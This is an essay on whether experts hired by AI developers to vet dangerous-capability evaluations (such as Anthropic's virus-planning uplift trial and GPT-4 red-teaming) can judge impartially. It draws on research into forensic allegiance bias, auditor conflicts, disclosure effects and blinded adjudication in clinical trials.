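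The expert's report was one of many inputs to the decision. Anthropic's testing team gathered the evidence from automated tests, trials and red-teaming into a report on the model's capabilities. A second internal team, whose job was to find weaknesses in such reports, criticised it. Both documents went to the company's responsible scaling officer and chief executive, who decided whether the model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic consulted outside experts on the results near the end, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation red-teamed the model during a one-week window. But the people who weighed the evidence and made the decision all worked for the company.

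Anthropic also ran an uplift trial, which left less to interpretation. In such a trial, researchers measure how much better people do a task with a model than without it. Participants with PhD-level expertise had to write out the steps for reconstructing a difficult virus, some with Opus 4.5 and others with only the internet. Deloitte Consulting designed the trial and the marking scheme. Anthropic had registered in advance that it would count the result as an important signal of growing capability if participants without the model were outscored more than twofold by the group with it, or if that group's plans averaged fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18.

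The group with Opus 4.5 scored 0.668, which was 1.97 times the other group's score, and averaged 5.8 critical failures. The group without the model therefore scored about 0.34, and a score of about 0.68 with the model would have crossed the line. The result fell only about 0.01 short, so a slightly different set of participants might have crossed it. Anthropic considered its lines very conservative, because even one critical failure would probably make a plan useless, and said it might revise them. Readers could not have worked out how close the model came if Anthropic had published only an expert's view that the model was "not yet" a serious help.

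Neither the trial nor the red-teaming could settle whether Opus 4.5 had reached the threshold, which was the ability to raise a second-tier state's biological weapons programme to the level of a first-tier one. A virologist can vouch for the score given to a laboratory plan without knowing how a state runs a weapons programme. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the threshold, but admitted that this was less clear than it would have liked. Part of the reason was that much of the information about such programmes is restricted, which limited Anthropic's understanding of them.

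In what OpenAI calls "subject-matter expert probing", the biologists on its panel score how much a model would help people like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI uses these scores in its own assessment of the model. The experts can compare the model's advice with what they already know, so their score for people like themselves has a fairly solid basis. To score the help to a novice, they have to imagine not knowing things they learned decades ago. They may overlook a step that would defeat a beginner, or assume that a beginner would get stuck at a step the model could talk them through. A trial with real novices would measure directly how much the model helps them.

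A panel is less likely than a single expert to miss something. If each expert has a 30% chance of finding a model's dangerous ability in two days, one expert will miss it 70% of the time, while five working independently will all miss it only about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). Experts with the same training tend to look in the same places, which makes the real figure higher. An expert who finds a dangerous ability has shown that it exists, regardless of the panel's size or who paid for it. But a developer that wants to release a model usually needs experts to find nothing, and finding nothing in two days shows much less.

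### Taking part without endorsing

Red-teamers who were only trying to break a product can easily look like its supporters. OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4 describes tests by more than 50 outside experts in fields such as biological risk, cybersecurity and international security. OpenAI thanks many of them by name in the card but states that taking part was not an endorsement of its deployment plans or policies.

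The notice distinguishes reporting findings to OpenAI from vouching for the model publicly, a difference that a list of distinguished names tends to obscure. The testers had told OpenAI what they found, but they had not told the public that the tests were sufficient, that OpenAI had fixed the problems or that it should release the model. They were hardly in a position to do so, because they had worked with early versions of GPT-4, and OpenAI then used their findings to change the model. A chemist who had obtained a dangerous answer from an early version could not know from that test whether the released version would still give it.

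This kind of notice protects the testers' reputations better than it informs readers. OpenAI could still mention the number of experts when it announced GPT-4, which would probably reassure people who read only the announcement and never saw the notice in the system card. Readers also can't tell from the notice whether any testers opposed the release. A developer could ask each tester whether they opposed it, whether they had enough time and access to find the serious problems, and whether the published account matches what they reported, then publish the answers next to their names.

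Naming GPT-4's red-teamers at least let others ask them about their work, and several later discussed it in public, including their worries about the model. Anthropic's biosecurity expert may have had good reasons to remain anonymous, since people who know how to design dangerous pathogens have to think about their own safety. But anonymity means readers know the expert's opinion only through the company's summary and can't look up the expert's record or other ties to the industry.

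## Does an expert's judgement change with who pays for it?

A biologist whom Anthropic hires to probe a new model owes the public an honest opinion, but Anthropic has a stake in that opinion, and it chose the biologist and pays them. Psychologists who testify in American courts and accountants who audit companies are in much the same position. Readers of a system card see only what an expert concluded for one client, not what the same expert would have concluded for another. Researchers have made that comparison with psychologists and accountants.

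### How a tie can weaken an honest opinion

A developer can influence an expert's approval without anyone lying. The developer chooses the expert, and people who know a field well usually know which colleagues think highly of their work. The expert may also hope for another contract. Kalkar and colleagues point out that outside evaluations typically happen only when a leading developer agrees to or commissions them, so an evaluator who wants more of this work has few clients to choose from.

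Experts who helped design a test may also find its flaws harder to see. A player who has spent weeks settling on a speed limit for AlphaStar has already thought of the obvious objections and answered them. A developer can word its question so that approval is the easiest answer, as Anthropic did when the lowest option in its staff survey covered every chance below 50%. It can also leave unfavourable opinions out of the announcement, which makes the published ones misleading even if every expert was objective.

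Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call the gradual build-up of pressures like these "moral seduction". They wrote after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, and argued that most professionals don't notice their own conclusions shifting. If so, readers can learn very little from an expert's sincere assurance of independence, because an expert whose judgement had shifted would give the same assurance.

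### What choosing the expert does to the odds

Some invented numbers show how much selective quotation can matter. Suppose a reader thinks the conditions of an AI test are equally likely to be fair or unfair, and an expert approves 90% of fair tests and 30% of unfair ones. Out of 100 fair tests and 100 unfair ones, the expert would approve 90 and 30. Since 90 of those 120 approvals are for fair tests, an approval raises the reader's confidence that the conditions are fair from 50% to 75%.

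Now suppose the developer privately asks three such experts, who judge independently, and quotes one who approves. If the conditions are fair, at least one expert will approve 99.9% of the time (1 − 0.1³). If they are unfair, at least one will still approve 65.7% of the time (1 − 0.7³). The quotation now raises the reader's confidence that the conditions are fair only to 0.999 / (0.999 + 0.657), or about 60%. With ten experts, it would be 51%, and the quotation would be almost no evidence of fairness.

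The reader sees the same quotation whether one, two or three experts approved. A reader who saw all three answers would be 96% confident if every expert had approved, 56% if two had, and 6% if one had. A developer that is sure of its test would therefore do better to promise in advance to publish all three. Real experts share training and habits, so they agree more often than independent ones would, which gives a developer less to choose from and moves the reader's confidence from 60% towards 75%. But a developer that already knows which experts are lenient can ask just one of those.

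Experts also choose whom they will work for. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, analysed answers from 206 forensic psychologists who worked in places with the death penalty. Of these, 68% would take a capital case from the prosecution, the defence or the court, and 20% would take none. Another 9% would work for the defence but not the prosecution, while nobody would do the reverse. The psychologists who would refuse only the prosecution supported the death penalty less than those who would work for anyone (2.0 against 3.3 on a nine-point scale). Experts who distrust an AI company may likewise turn down its fee or its confidentiality terms, which would leave the company a friendlier pool to choose from.

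### Forensic experts hired by one side

Because of this sorting, court records can't show whether being hired also changes an expert's mind. In *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, Murrie and Boccaccini (2014) call such a change an allegiance effect, to distinguish it from the effect of lawyers choosing experts who already agree with them. To isolate it, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, 2013) deceived 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists into believing they were consulting on a real case.

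According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the experts received free training in two standard instruments for rating how dangerous an offender is, and came back three weeks later to score files for $100 each. A lawyer talked to them for 15 minutes, telling half that he worked for the prosecution and half that he worked for the defence. They all then scored the same sex offenders, and only four experts guessed that the case was invented.

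One of the instruments, the PCL-R, measures psychopathy and leaves a good deal to the expert's judgement. In research settings, two experts who score the same person come within two points of each other 92% of the time. In this study, the prosecution's experts scored the three main offenders about three points higher on average than the defence's experts. The researchers also compared every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as if the two had opposed each other in court. The prosecution's score was more than six points higher in 29% of these pairs, while ordinary disagreement should have produced such a gap in fewer than 3%. The differences were smaller on the other instrument, the Static-99, which is more standardised.

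The largest effect was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score an offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the side made no difference. That is a large difference for a 15-minute talk, though the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* notes that not every expert showed the bias.

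The experts were assigned to sides at random, so their earlier views can't explain the gap. But loyalty to the team, the lawyer's framing and the hope of more work were all present at once, so the researchers couldn't tell which of them mattered. Both sides also paid the same fee, so the experiment compared experts working for different clients, not paid experts with unpaid ones. There was no neutral group, so the judgements of the defence's experts may have shifted as much as those of the prosecution's.

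An AI developer's experts often spend far longer than 15 minutes with its staff, which could strengthen their allegiance. But an expert in a court case knows there is an opposing side and may feel expected to argue against it, whereas an AI evaluation usually has no declared opponent. The difference between the two instruments probably applies best to AI evaluations, so allegiance should do less harm when an expert checks answers against a key than when an expert judges how much a model would help somebody build a weapon.

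Bradley McAuliff and Jeana Arter found another limit when they asked 100 experts on children's testimony to review a police interview with a five-year-old for either the prosecution or the defence. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*, whose title reverses the result, reports that the experts planned testimony favouring their own side only when the interview was reasonably sound. When the officer's questions were badly suggestive, the prosecution's experts also focused on the problems. The experts' ratings of the interview's quality did not differ significantly between the two sides. A paid expert is therefore more likely to speak up about a clearly unfair test than about a debatable one, and most disputes over AI evaluations are about debatable tests.

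Later attempts to reproduce the allegiance effect have had mixed results. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to assess an accusation of child abuse on behalf of the defence, the accuser's side or the court. The groups' credibility ratings did not differ significantly, but participants working for the defence emphasised evidence that undermined the accusation more than those on the accuser's side did. Having participants compare each piece of evidence with each hypothesis in a grid did not help. Otzipka and Volbert also describe earlier experiments by others, including one in which letters from the opposing sides produced no allegiance effect. Participants in the 2026 study were playing a role online for a voucher worth a few euros, so it isn't surprising that the effect was weaker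 than in the 2013 experiment.

Allegiance can also affect how experts present a score. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* describes a survey in which evaluators for the defence tended to prefer reporting an offender's chance of reoffending within five years, and those for the prosecution the chance within ten, which is naturally higher. The survey can't show whether working for one side changed evaluators' preferences or whether each side chose evaluators who already had them. Both figures can be accurate, just as "less than two" and "roughly two" were both accurate descriptions of Anthropic's estimate of its own acceleration.

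### Auditors and their clients

An expert who approves a developer's test is accepting someone else's work, as an auditor does when approving a company's accounts. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors at one of the four largest US accounting firms five invented cases in which the rules had no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor (p = 0.037). The difference is about one extra approval in 12 or 13 decisions, or roughly 0.4 standard deviations.

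Nobody paid these auditors according to their answers, and they never met a client. They also had reason to be careful. The consent form mentioned "Auditor independence and bias", and all of them had recently left Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. The experiment therefore tests little more than the effect of thinking about whom one works for, and a real contract might have a larger effect.

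Even so, the effect is modest compared with that of selection. Suppose a tie made the hypothetical expert from earlier approve unfair conditions 38% of the time instead of 30%, while still approving fair ones at the same rate. An approval would then raise the reader's confidence to 70% instead of 75%, whereas choosing which of three unbiased experts to quote lowered it to 60%.

Moore and colleagues ran two further experiments, each with 112 people recruited through newspapers and campus flyers, to find out whether money or loyalty was responsible. Each group of four had a buyer and a seller of a company, and an adviser for each. After advising their clients, the advisers privately told the experimenter what they thought the company was worth. They earned a bonus if their estimate was close to that of eight accounting and finance professors, which was $14 million.

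In the first of these experiments, the sellers' advisers gave an average estimate of $17.6 million and the buyers' advisers $9.8 million, although both groups had read the same information and had a reason to be accurate. The advisers realised that their role had influenced them, but their own estimates of that influence account for only about $1 million of the $7.8 million gap.

How advisers were paid made no significant difference to the bias in their private valuations. Some received a fixed fee, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some could receive up to $10 of future business from the client. But with only about 19 advisers in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The hope of future business did change what advisers told their clients. Only 17% of the advisers with that incentive endorsed the client's valuation unchanged, compared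 with about half of the others, and most of the changes this group suggested would have made the client's position more extreme. In the second experiment, every adviser received the same fixed fee, and the bias appeared again. It was not significantly stronger when advisers had got to know their clients first.

OpenAI's payments to assessors don't depend on their findings, but these advisers leaned towards their own side even when their fee was fixed. Like Wünsch with AlphaStar, they had first helped a client and then tried to judge impartially. None of these experiments closely tests whether people overlook flaws in a test they helped to design, though this one comes nearest. Young adults valuing an invented company for a few dollars also have much less at stake than professionals do. Better evidence on real fees comes from a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat that changed who chose and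 paid environmental auditors.

### Whether disclosure helps

The usual remedy for a financial tie is to disclose it so that people can allow for it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that this can make matters worse. In one experiment, detailed in Cain's dissertation of the same name, 147 students either estimated the value of coins in jars or advised the estimators. The advisers could examine each jar closely, while the estimators saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more for accurate guesses. The jars held $18.16 on average.

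| What earned the adviser more | Average advice | Average estimate | Average error of the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 |
| A high estimate, without the estimator knowing | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 |
| A high estimate, and the estimator knew | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure raised the advice by another $4, but the estimators discounted it by only about $2.50 more, so their guesses were less accurate. Their average guess of $18.14 was almost exactly right only because guesses that were far too high and far too low cancelled out. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examines two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect, or they may feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned.

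A weakness of the coin experiment was that people tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes brought them closer to the truth. A second experiment with 261 people used the sale prices of real houses, which participants estimated more accurately. Advisers with a reason to inflate the price suggested about $236,000 on average when the conflict was hidden and $255,000 when they had to disclose it, while those paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000. A direct replication also found that disclosure made the advice more biased. Disclosure had little or no effect on people's estimates in the replication, although in the two studies combined, people who received the disclosure earned less.

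*The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) reviews later work, whose results depended heavily on the setting. In one experiment, people chose between two lotteries, one worth more than twice as much as the other. Most of the advisers stood to gain from recommending the worse one, and did so. The bad advice was followed by 52% of people when the advisers hid their interest and 81% when they disclosed it. Disclosure made people trust the advice less, but more of them followed it because they felt uncomfortable depriving the adviser of a reward. This pressure was much weaker when the disclosure came from a third party. People who read a quotation in an AI company's announcement never have to face the expert, so this pressure shouldn't affect them much.

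Readers may mistake a disclosure of payment for a credential. When a blogger's post disclosed that the company it praised had paid for it, young readers rated the blogger's expertise higher and found the post more persuasive, and fewer than half remembered the disclosure. A reader who learns that an expert worked closely with an AI team may similarly think of the expert's inside knowledge before the conflict of interest. In a trial with about 1,900 patients at the Cleveland Clinic, however, letters about doctors' payments from industry informed many patients but did not change how much they trusted their doctors.

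Disclosure seems to work better when experts can still avoid the financial tie. In three experiments with real money, *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) found that disclosure can help when advisers have that choice. An expert who knows from the start that a fee or shareholding will be listed beside their quotation may decide not to take the money or shares. Telling readers about a tie afterwards is still better than hiding it, because they can't allow for something they don't know about, but they probably won't allow for it enough.

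### Reputation, inside knowledge and outsiders' biases

Concern for their reputation may make experts less biased, since a champion who vouched for a rigged match would look foolish. In some experiments, advisers did give less biased advice when they could build a reputation or when clients could punish them. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that these experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to detect. Advisers knew the range in which the true value lay, and some gave advice outside it, so feedback could expose them as liars. Feedback can't provide such proof against a professional who is sincerely biased on a debatable question.

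How well reputation keeps experts honest depends on whether anyone can later show that they were wrong. Wünsch risked his reputation, because thousands of players could watch AlphaStar's replays. An expert who says that a model poses a very low risk of catastrophe will hardly ever be clearly refuted, because even a model with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe probably won't cause one.

It also matters whose good opinion the expert needs. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, conclude that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients, but in their experiment the clients were the people being advised. An expert who approves an AI evaluation works for the developer, and the approval might mislead readers, so competition for work could reward the most agreeable expert. Accounting has the same problem. Arthur Andersen had a strong reputation to lose,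 yet Moore, Tetlock and colleagues recount that before Enron fell, regulators found that the firm had helped another client, Waste Management, hide its true accounts. Waste Management had overstated its earnings by $1.43 billion.

A better defence of insiders is that they know where to look and often find faults. OpenAI's hired engineers found defects in a benchmark that OpenAI had promoted, and the expert whom Anthropic engaged reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had produced credible ideas for biological threats. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a tied expert approves 95% of fair tests and 60% of unfair ones. If a reader starts from even odds, this expert's approval raises their confidence that the test is fair to only 61%, compared with 75% for the untied expert's. But a refusal lowers it to 11%, close to the 12.5% that would follow the untied expert's refusal. Readers can therefore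 give a tied expert's criticism about as much weight as an untied expert's, while giving less weight to a tied expert's praise.

Unpaid outsiders have their own biases. Some of Neal's psychologists had strong views on the death penalty before anyone hired them, and assessors in clinical trials can lean towards the result they hope for without being paid to. A volunteer who examines an AI company's test may be an enthusiast, a long-standing critic or, like the DeepMind researcher who disputed OpenAI's olympiad medal, a competitor. Replacing a paid expert with one unpaid outsider could replace one bias with another. Several outsiders whom the developer did not choose are less of a worry, because their biases are unlikely to all favour the developer, while the biases of experts it picked may well.

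## How do clinical trials limit the sponsor's influence on outcome judgements?

A drug company testing a new medicine is in much the same position as an AI developer testing its own model. It usually designs the trial, chooses the doctors who run it and pays them, and it can lose a lot of money if the drug fails. Regulators accept this, partly because few others would pay for the trials, but their rules are meant to control what each person in a trial knows, so that the people who judge the outcomes can't tell which patients took the new drug.

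### Five jobs in one trial

A randomised trial assigns each patient by chance to the new treatment or a comparison, such as an older drug or a placebo. The sponsor, usually the drug's maker, is the organisation responsible for the trial. Investigators, mostly hospital doctors, treat the patients and report what happens to them. Some trials add outcome assessors, who only examine patients or scans and record the result. For events such as heart attacks, an adjudication committee may decide whether each reported case meets the definition in the protocol, the plan written before the trial began. A data monitoring committee reviews the results as they come in and advises whether the trial should continue.

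The main international rules are in the European Medicines Agency (EMA) edition of the *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), a text that drug regulators and industry bodies agreed on. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published its own edition in September 2025. FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) covers these committees in more detail, though FDA still listed it as a draft in July 2026. The table combines these rules with ordinary practice.

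| Role | Who appoints and pays | What it sees during the trial | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Pays for the trial | Overall progress, but normally no results by treatment group | The whole trial |
| Investigators | Sponsor selects them and pays them or their hospital | Their own patients, and also the treatment if the trial is not blinded | A patient's treatment, or their own part in the trial |
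| Outcome assessors | Sponsor or hospital | The patient, scan or record, ideally without the treatment | Nothing |
| Adjudication committee | Sponsor | Records of reported events, normally without the treatment | Nothing |
| Data monitoring committee | Sponsor or the trial's steering committee appoints it; sponsor pays | Results so far, by treatment group | Nothing directly; it advises the sponsor |

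The sponsor's money reaches everyone in the table, so few of them would strictly count as independent reviewers. The protection comes mostly from restricting what each of them can see. For example, the FDA advises that members of a data monitoring committee should not also adjudicate events, because they know which trial group is doing better. The sponsor should not see the comparison between trial groups, even if they are labelled only A and B. The sponsor can then change the protocol in response to news from another trial without being suspected of steering its own trial towards a result it has already seen.

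These rules define independence fairly loosely. The FDA's draft allows the sponsor to pay committee members for their work but excludes people with other ongoing financial ties to the sponsor or its direct competitors. It also advises against appointing people known to have strong views on the treatment. The FDA concedes that a very strict rule would exclude the researchers who know most, since nearly all of them have worked with somebody in the field. The international guideline calls for relevant expertise, written procedures and a record of decisions, but on independence it calls only for "managed conflicts of interest".

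A sponsor can often run a trial without one of these committees. US regulations require a data monitoring committee only for certain emergency trials in which patients can't consent, although the FDA strongly recommends one whenever patients risk death or serious harm. A sponsor can also reject the committee's advice. However, the FDA can ask for the committee's records after the trial, and regulators and ethics committees can halt a trial against the sponsor's wishes.

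The sponsor's own auditors must be independent of the trial they audit, but the international guideline advises regulators not to request their reports routinely, to preserve the independence and value of the audits. Auditors may well write more frankly for a manager who wants to fix a problem than for an agency that could punish the company for it. However, outsiders learn little from knowing that such an audit took place.

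### What investigators must declare

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Financial Disclosure by Clinical Investigators* (1998) also requires a company that applies to sell a drug in the US to report certain financial ties between the sponsor and the investigators, or certify that there are none. When FDA officials proposed the rule in 1994, they were concerned about arrangements that could affect the reliability of the data, above all pay that varies with the result.

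The other interests that the University of Kentucky lists for its researchers include a patent on the product, any stake in a sponsor that isn't publicly traded, and more than $50,000 of shares in one that is. The rule covers shares held during the study or in the year after it. Other payments, such as research grants, count once they exceed $25,000, but the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) excludes the cost of conducting the study. A hospital could therefore receive $200,000 for running the trial, and its doctors would not have to declare it. The company must separately identify any investigators who are its own employees.

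These disclosures go to the FDA, which can audit an investigator's data, ask for another study or refuse to rely on the trial. Participants in the disclosure experiments with jars of coins, by contrast, could only guess how far to discount the advice they were given.

### One patient, two assessors

Some trials have had two assessors judge the same patients, one who knew the treatment and one who did not, which allows a direct test of whether blinding matters. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) pooled 21 such trials with 4,391 patients. The outcomes were yes-or-no, such as whether a wound had healed, and most required judgement.

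The researchers compared odds ratios. Suppose blinded assessors find unhealed wounds in 30 of 100 treated patients and 40 of 100 untreated ones. The odds of failure are 30/70 with treatment and 40/60 without it. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 0.64, and a lower ratio favours the treatment. Now suppose unblinded assessors agree with them about everyone except eight treated patients, whose wounds they consider healed. The odds ratio falls to (22/78) / (40/60), or 0.42, which exaggerates the benefit by about a third.

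That is close to the average in the real trials, where unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio by 36% (95% confidence interval 4% to 57%). They were more optimistic than the blinded assessors in 15 of the 21 trials.

The two sets of assessors typically agreed on 78% of patients. Most of their disagreements cancelled out, and in the typical trial, reclassifying just 3% of patients would have removed the bias. They disagreed more often about patients who had received the new treatment (28%) than about those in the control groups (16%). Raters can therefore have a high rate of agreement, like the one OpenAI published for its clinicians, even when bias is large enough to change the result.

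The same researchers carried out companion reviews for two other types of outcome. The table shows the averages, which *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* also compares.

| Type of outcome | Trials behind the average | Average exaggeration by unblinded assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, such as a healed wound | 21 | 36% of the odds ratio |
| Score on a scale, such as severity of illness | 16 | 68% of the effect size |
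| Time until an event, such as a relapse | 7 | 27% of the hazard ratio, which compares how quickly events occur |

The 68% and 36% figures measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. The 68% corresponds to about a quarter of a standard deviation, added to a small true effect, and its confidence interval runs from 14% to 230%.

The seven trials in the last row leave out four unusual ones. According to *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (2014), those four compared the oral and intravenous forms of the same drug for an eye infection, and the unblinded assessors favoured the older, intravenous form. They may have doubted that a pill could work as well. If so, assessors favour whichever treatment they expect to work better, which is usually but not always the new one.

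Researchers later extended the search to 2024 and found 43 usable trials for the first two types of outcome combined, with an average exaggeration of 29%. The exaggeration was larger in industry-funded trials, which fits the worry about sponsors, although these trials may differ from others in many ways.

Moustgaard and colleagues (2020) found less cause for alarm when they compared blinded trials with unblinded trials of the same treatments. Across 142 meta-analyses, there was no evidence that results differed on average. But trials of the same treatment can also differ in their patients, doses and general quality, which could hide a bias or create the appearance of one. Having a blinded and an unblinded assessor judge the same patient avoids this problem, but researchers may do this mainly when they expect assessors to be biased, so these trials may not be typical. *The impact of blinding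 on trial results*, a later review of both kinds of evidence, reports moderate confidence in the comparisons within trials for yes-or-no outcomes and low confidence in those between trials.

The average bias across medicine is therefore uncertain, but it probably depends on how much judgement the outcome needs. Establishing that a patient has died, for example, does not require a blinded assessor. In the 2012 review, the exaggeration was 45% for clearly subjective outcomes and 7% for moderately subjective ones, although the trend was not statistically significant.

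### Reading the scans again

Many cancer trials measure progression-free survival, the time until a patient's tumours grow or the patient dies. The local investigator compares each new scan with earlier ones, using standard rules on how much growth counts as progression. The rules leave room for judgement, for instance about whether a faint new shadow is a tumour. Hiding the treatment also doesn't always work. *Local Investigators Significantly Overestimate Overall Response Rates* points out that side effects can reveal which drug a patient is taking.

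In a blinded independent central review, radiologists outside the trial site read the same scans without knowing which treatment the patient received. Their readings can also be wrong, because radiologists disagree with one another. Once the local doctor declares progression, the patient often changes treatment and the trial's scans stop, so the central readers may never see growth that would have become obvious a month later. Some disagreement between the local doctor and the central readers is therefore normal even if nobody is biased.

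In 2011, Amit and colleagues, a working group from the drug industry, proposed two rates that help to tell ordinary disagreement from bias. Each is calculated separately for each treatment group:

Early discrepancy rate = (progressions the investigator called earlier than the central readers + progressions only the investigator called) ÷ all progressions the investigator called

Late discrepancy rate = (progressions the investigator called later than the central readers + progressions only the central readers called) ÷ all disagreements

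The table uses invented numbers for a drug that does nothing.

| Result for 100 patients in each group | New drug | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Both called progression at the same time | 30 | 36 |
| Both called it, the investigator earlier | 4 | 10 |
| Both called it, the investigator later | 10 | 4 |
| Only the investigator called it | 4 | 10 |
| Only the central readers called it | 10 | 4 |
| Neither called it | 42 | 36 |
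| Early discrepancy rate | 8/48 = 17% | 20/60 = 33% |
| Late discrepancy rate | 20/28 = 71% | 8/28 = 29% |

The investigators and central readers disagree about 28 patients in each group, so the overall rate of disagreement doesn't reveal the bias. But the investigators count 48 progressions with the new drug and 60 without it, while the central readers count 54 in each group. The drug's apparent benefit comes entirely from the investigators being slow to see growth in patients taking it and quick to see it in the others.

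If the investigators had been equally quick to record progression in both groups, they would have counted 60 progressions in each. They would still have disagreed with the central readers about 28 patients per group, but they would have correctly concluded that the drug made no difference. Disagreement favours one treatment only when its pattern differs between the groups. Equal amounts of random error in both groups still make a real benefit harder to detect.

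In real trials, central review has usually changed the results little. *Value of central review of RECIST v1.1 outcomes* describes a trial of regorafenib for advanced stomach and oesophageal cancer. Central readers disagreed with the local investigators about eight of 147 patients, but the hazard ratio was 0.39 from the local readings and 0.40 after the review. *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial* describes a larger trial in ovarian cancer, where central readers rejected the local finding of progression for 7% of patients in one group and 8% in the other. The evidence for the drug became slightly weaker but remained very strong.

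Pooled results are similar. The industry group found that local and central readings gave closely correlated estimates of treatment effects. *Survival Assessment by Central Review vs. Local Investigator in Metastatic Melanoma* (2026) also found little systematic difference, and concluded that trials may not always need a central reading for every patient. The industry group had suggested centrally reading a sample first and reviewing everyone only if the sample revealed a problem. This saves companies money, so the suggestion was in their interest, but the results support it. However, investigators in these trials often knew that someone would check their readings, and may have been more careful as a result.

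The reassurance doesn't apply to trials without a comparison group. As the title of *Local Investigators Significantly Overestimate Overall Response Rates* indicates, investigators in such trials report tumour shrinkage more often than central readers do. A doctor's leniency largely cancels out when two groups are compared, but with only one group it inflates the response rate.

### The disputed heart attacks in PLATO

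Adjudication is supposed to correct the investigators' errors, but critics can come to distrust the adjudication itself. This happened with PLATO, a trial sponsored by AstraZeneca that compared its drug ticagrelor with an older drug, clopidogrel. Ticagrelor reduces clotting in patients who have had a heart attack or are at immediate risk of one. The trial included more than 18,000 patients in 43 countries, according to BMJ Group's *Investigation raises new concerns over landmark trial for top-selling anti-platelet drug*. The results came out in 2009, and HCN's *Doubts Over Landmark Heart Drug Trial* summarises the main one as a 16% relative reduction in heart attacks, strokes and deaths from vascular causes combined.

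That figure relied on a central committee's decisions about which events counted. *Impact of Central Event Adjudication on the PLATO Trial Results*, an article critical of the trial, states that the benefit was not statistically significant using the events as hospitals had reported them. It also cites complaints that AstraZeneca's representatives had helped select the adjudicators and that the pool was "friendly".

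In 2012, Victor Serebruany, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, and Dan Atar compared the published heart attack counts from a trial of ticagrelor and clopidogrel with the hospitals' reports in FDA documents. The hospitals reported 44 fewer heart attacks among patients on ticagrelor than among those on clopidogrel, a difference that could have been chance (p = 0.095). After adjudication, the difference was 89.

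A committee's job is to find missed heart attacks and reject false ones, so it can legitimately change the numbers. The trial was double-blind, so neither the hospitals nor the committee should have known who was taking which drug, and corrections should have affected both groups about equally. Whether a shift of 45 is suspicious depends on how many diagnoses the committee changed, which can't be worked out from the net totals. If it had changed 500 at random, a shift at least that large in either direction would happen about one time in 23. With far fewer changes, a shift that large would be unlikely to happen by chance. A drug that prevents heart attacks would also account for part of the shift, because the other group would have more missed cases to find.

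The BMJ reports that Serebruany filed a whistleblower lawsuit in September 2012 accusing AstraZeneca of giving the US government false and fraudulent data. Cohen (2013), in *US lawyers investigate trial that secured license for AstraZeneca’s antiplatelet drug*, reported that the justice department had asked for documents about the trial. Successful whistleblowers receive a share of any money the government recovers, so Serebruany, the trial's most persistent critic, had a financial interest too.

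The department ended its investigation in August 2014. The trial's investigators responded that this "should remove any remaining doubts about the reliability of the trial results". But a decision not to pursue a fraud case doesn't establish that the committee classified the heart attacks correctly.

Peter Doshi, an editor at The BMJ, reopened the question in December 2024 after obtaining trial records under freedom of information law. He reported inconsistencies and omissions in the data. Fierce Pharma's *AstraZeneca faces new allegations over trial data for blood thinner Brilinta* reports that a second investigation seven months later found inaccuracies in two supporting studies. According to DocCheck's *Ticagrelor zu gut um wahr zu sein*, AstraZeneca told Serebruany that it had examined his concerns about the methods and found nothing. Neither a company's review of its own trial nor a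 critic's recount of totals can settle much. To resolve the dispute, a new committee would have to read the patients' files without knowing which treatment each patient received.

In RECORD, a trial of GlaxoSmithKline's diabetes drug rosiglitazone, doctors and patients knew who was taking which treatment. An FDA reviewer reported in 2010 that errors in the handling of cases tended to favour the drug. The FDA then required GlaxoSmithKline to arrange a new adjudication, which a blinded team at Duke University's clinical research institute carried out at the company's expense. The results, published in 2013, were close to the original ones, and the FDA lifted most of its restrictions on the drug. The new adjudication did far more to answer the complaint than argument from either side could have, although the team relied on the original doctors' records and could not recover events that nobody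 had written down.

### What an AI test can borrow

The easiest practice to copy is writing the definitions down first, as Anthropic did for its virology trial. An adjudication charter for the company's staff survey could have specified in advance who would receive follow-up questions and how to count a missing answer. The five changed answers would then have followed a rule set before anyone saw them.

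Blinding also transfers well to AI evaluations in which experts judge written work, as they did in GDPval. Red-teamers can't be blinded in the same way because they have to interact with the model, but a second expert can read their transcripts, labelled only with a code, and decide whether each one meets a fixed definition of dangerous help.

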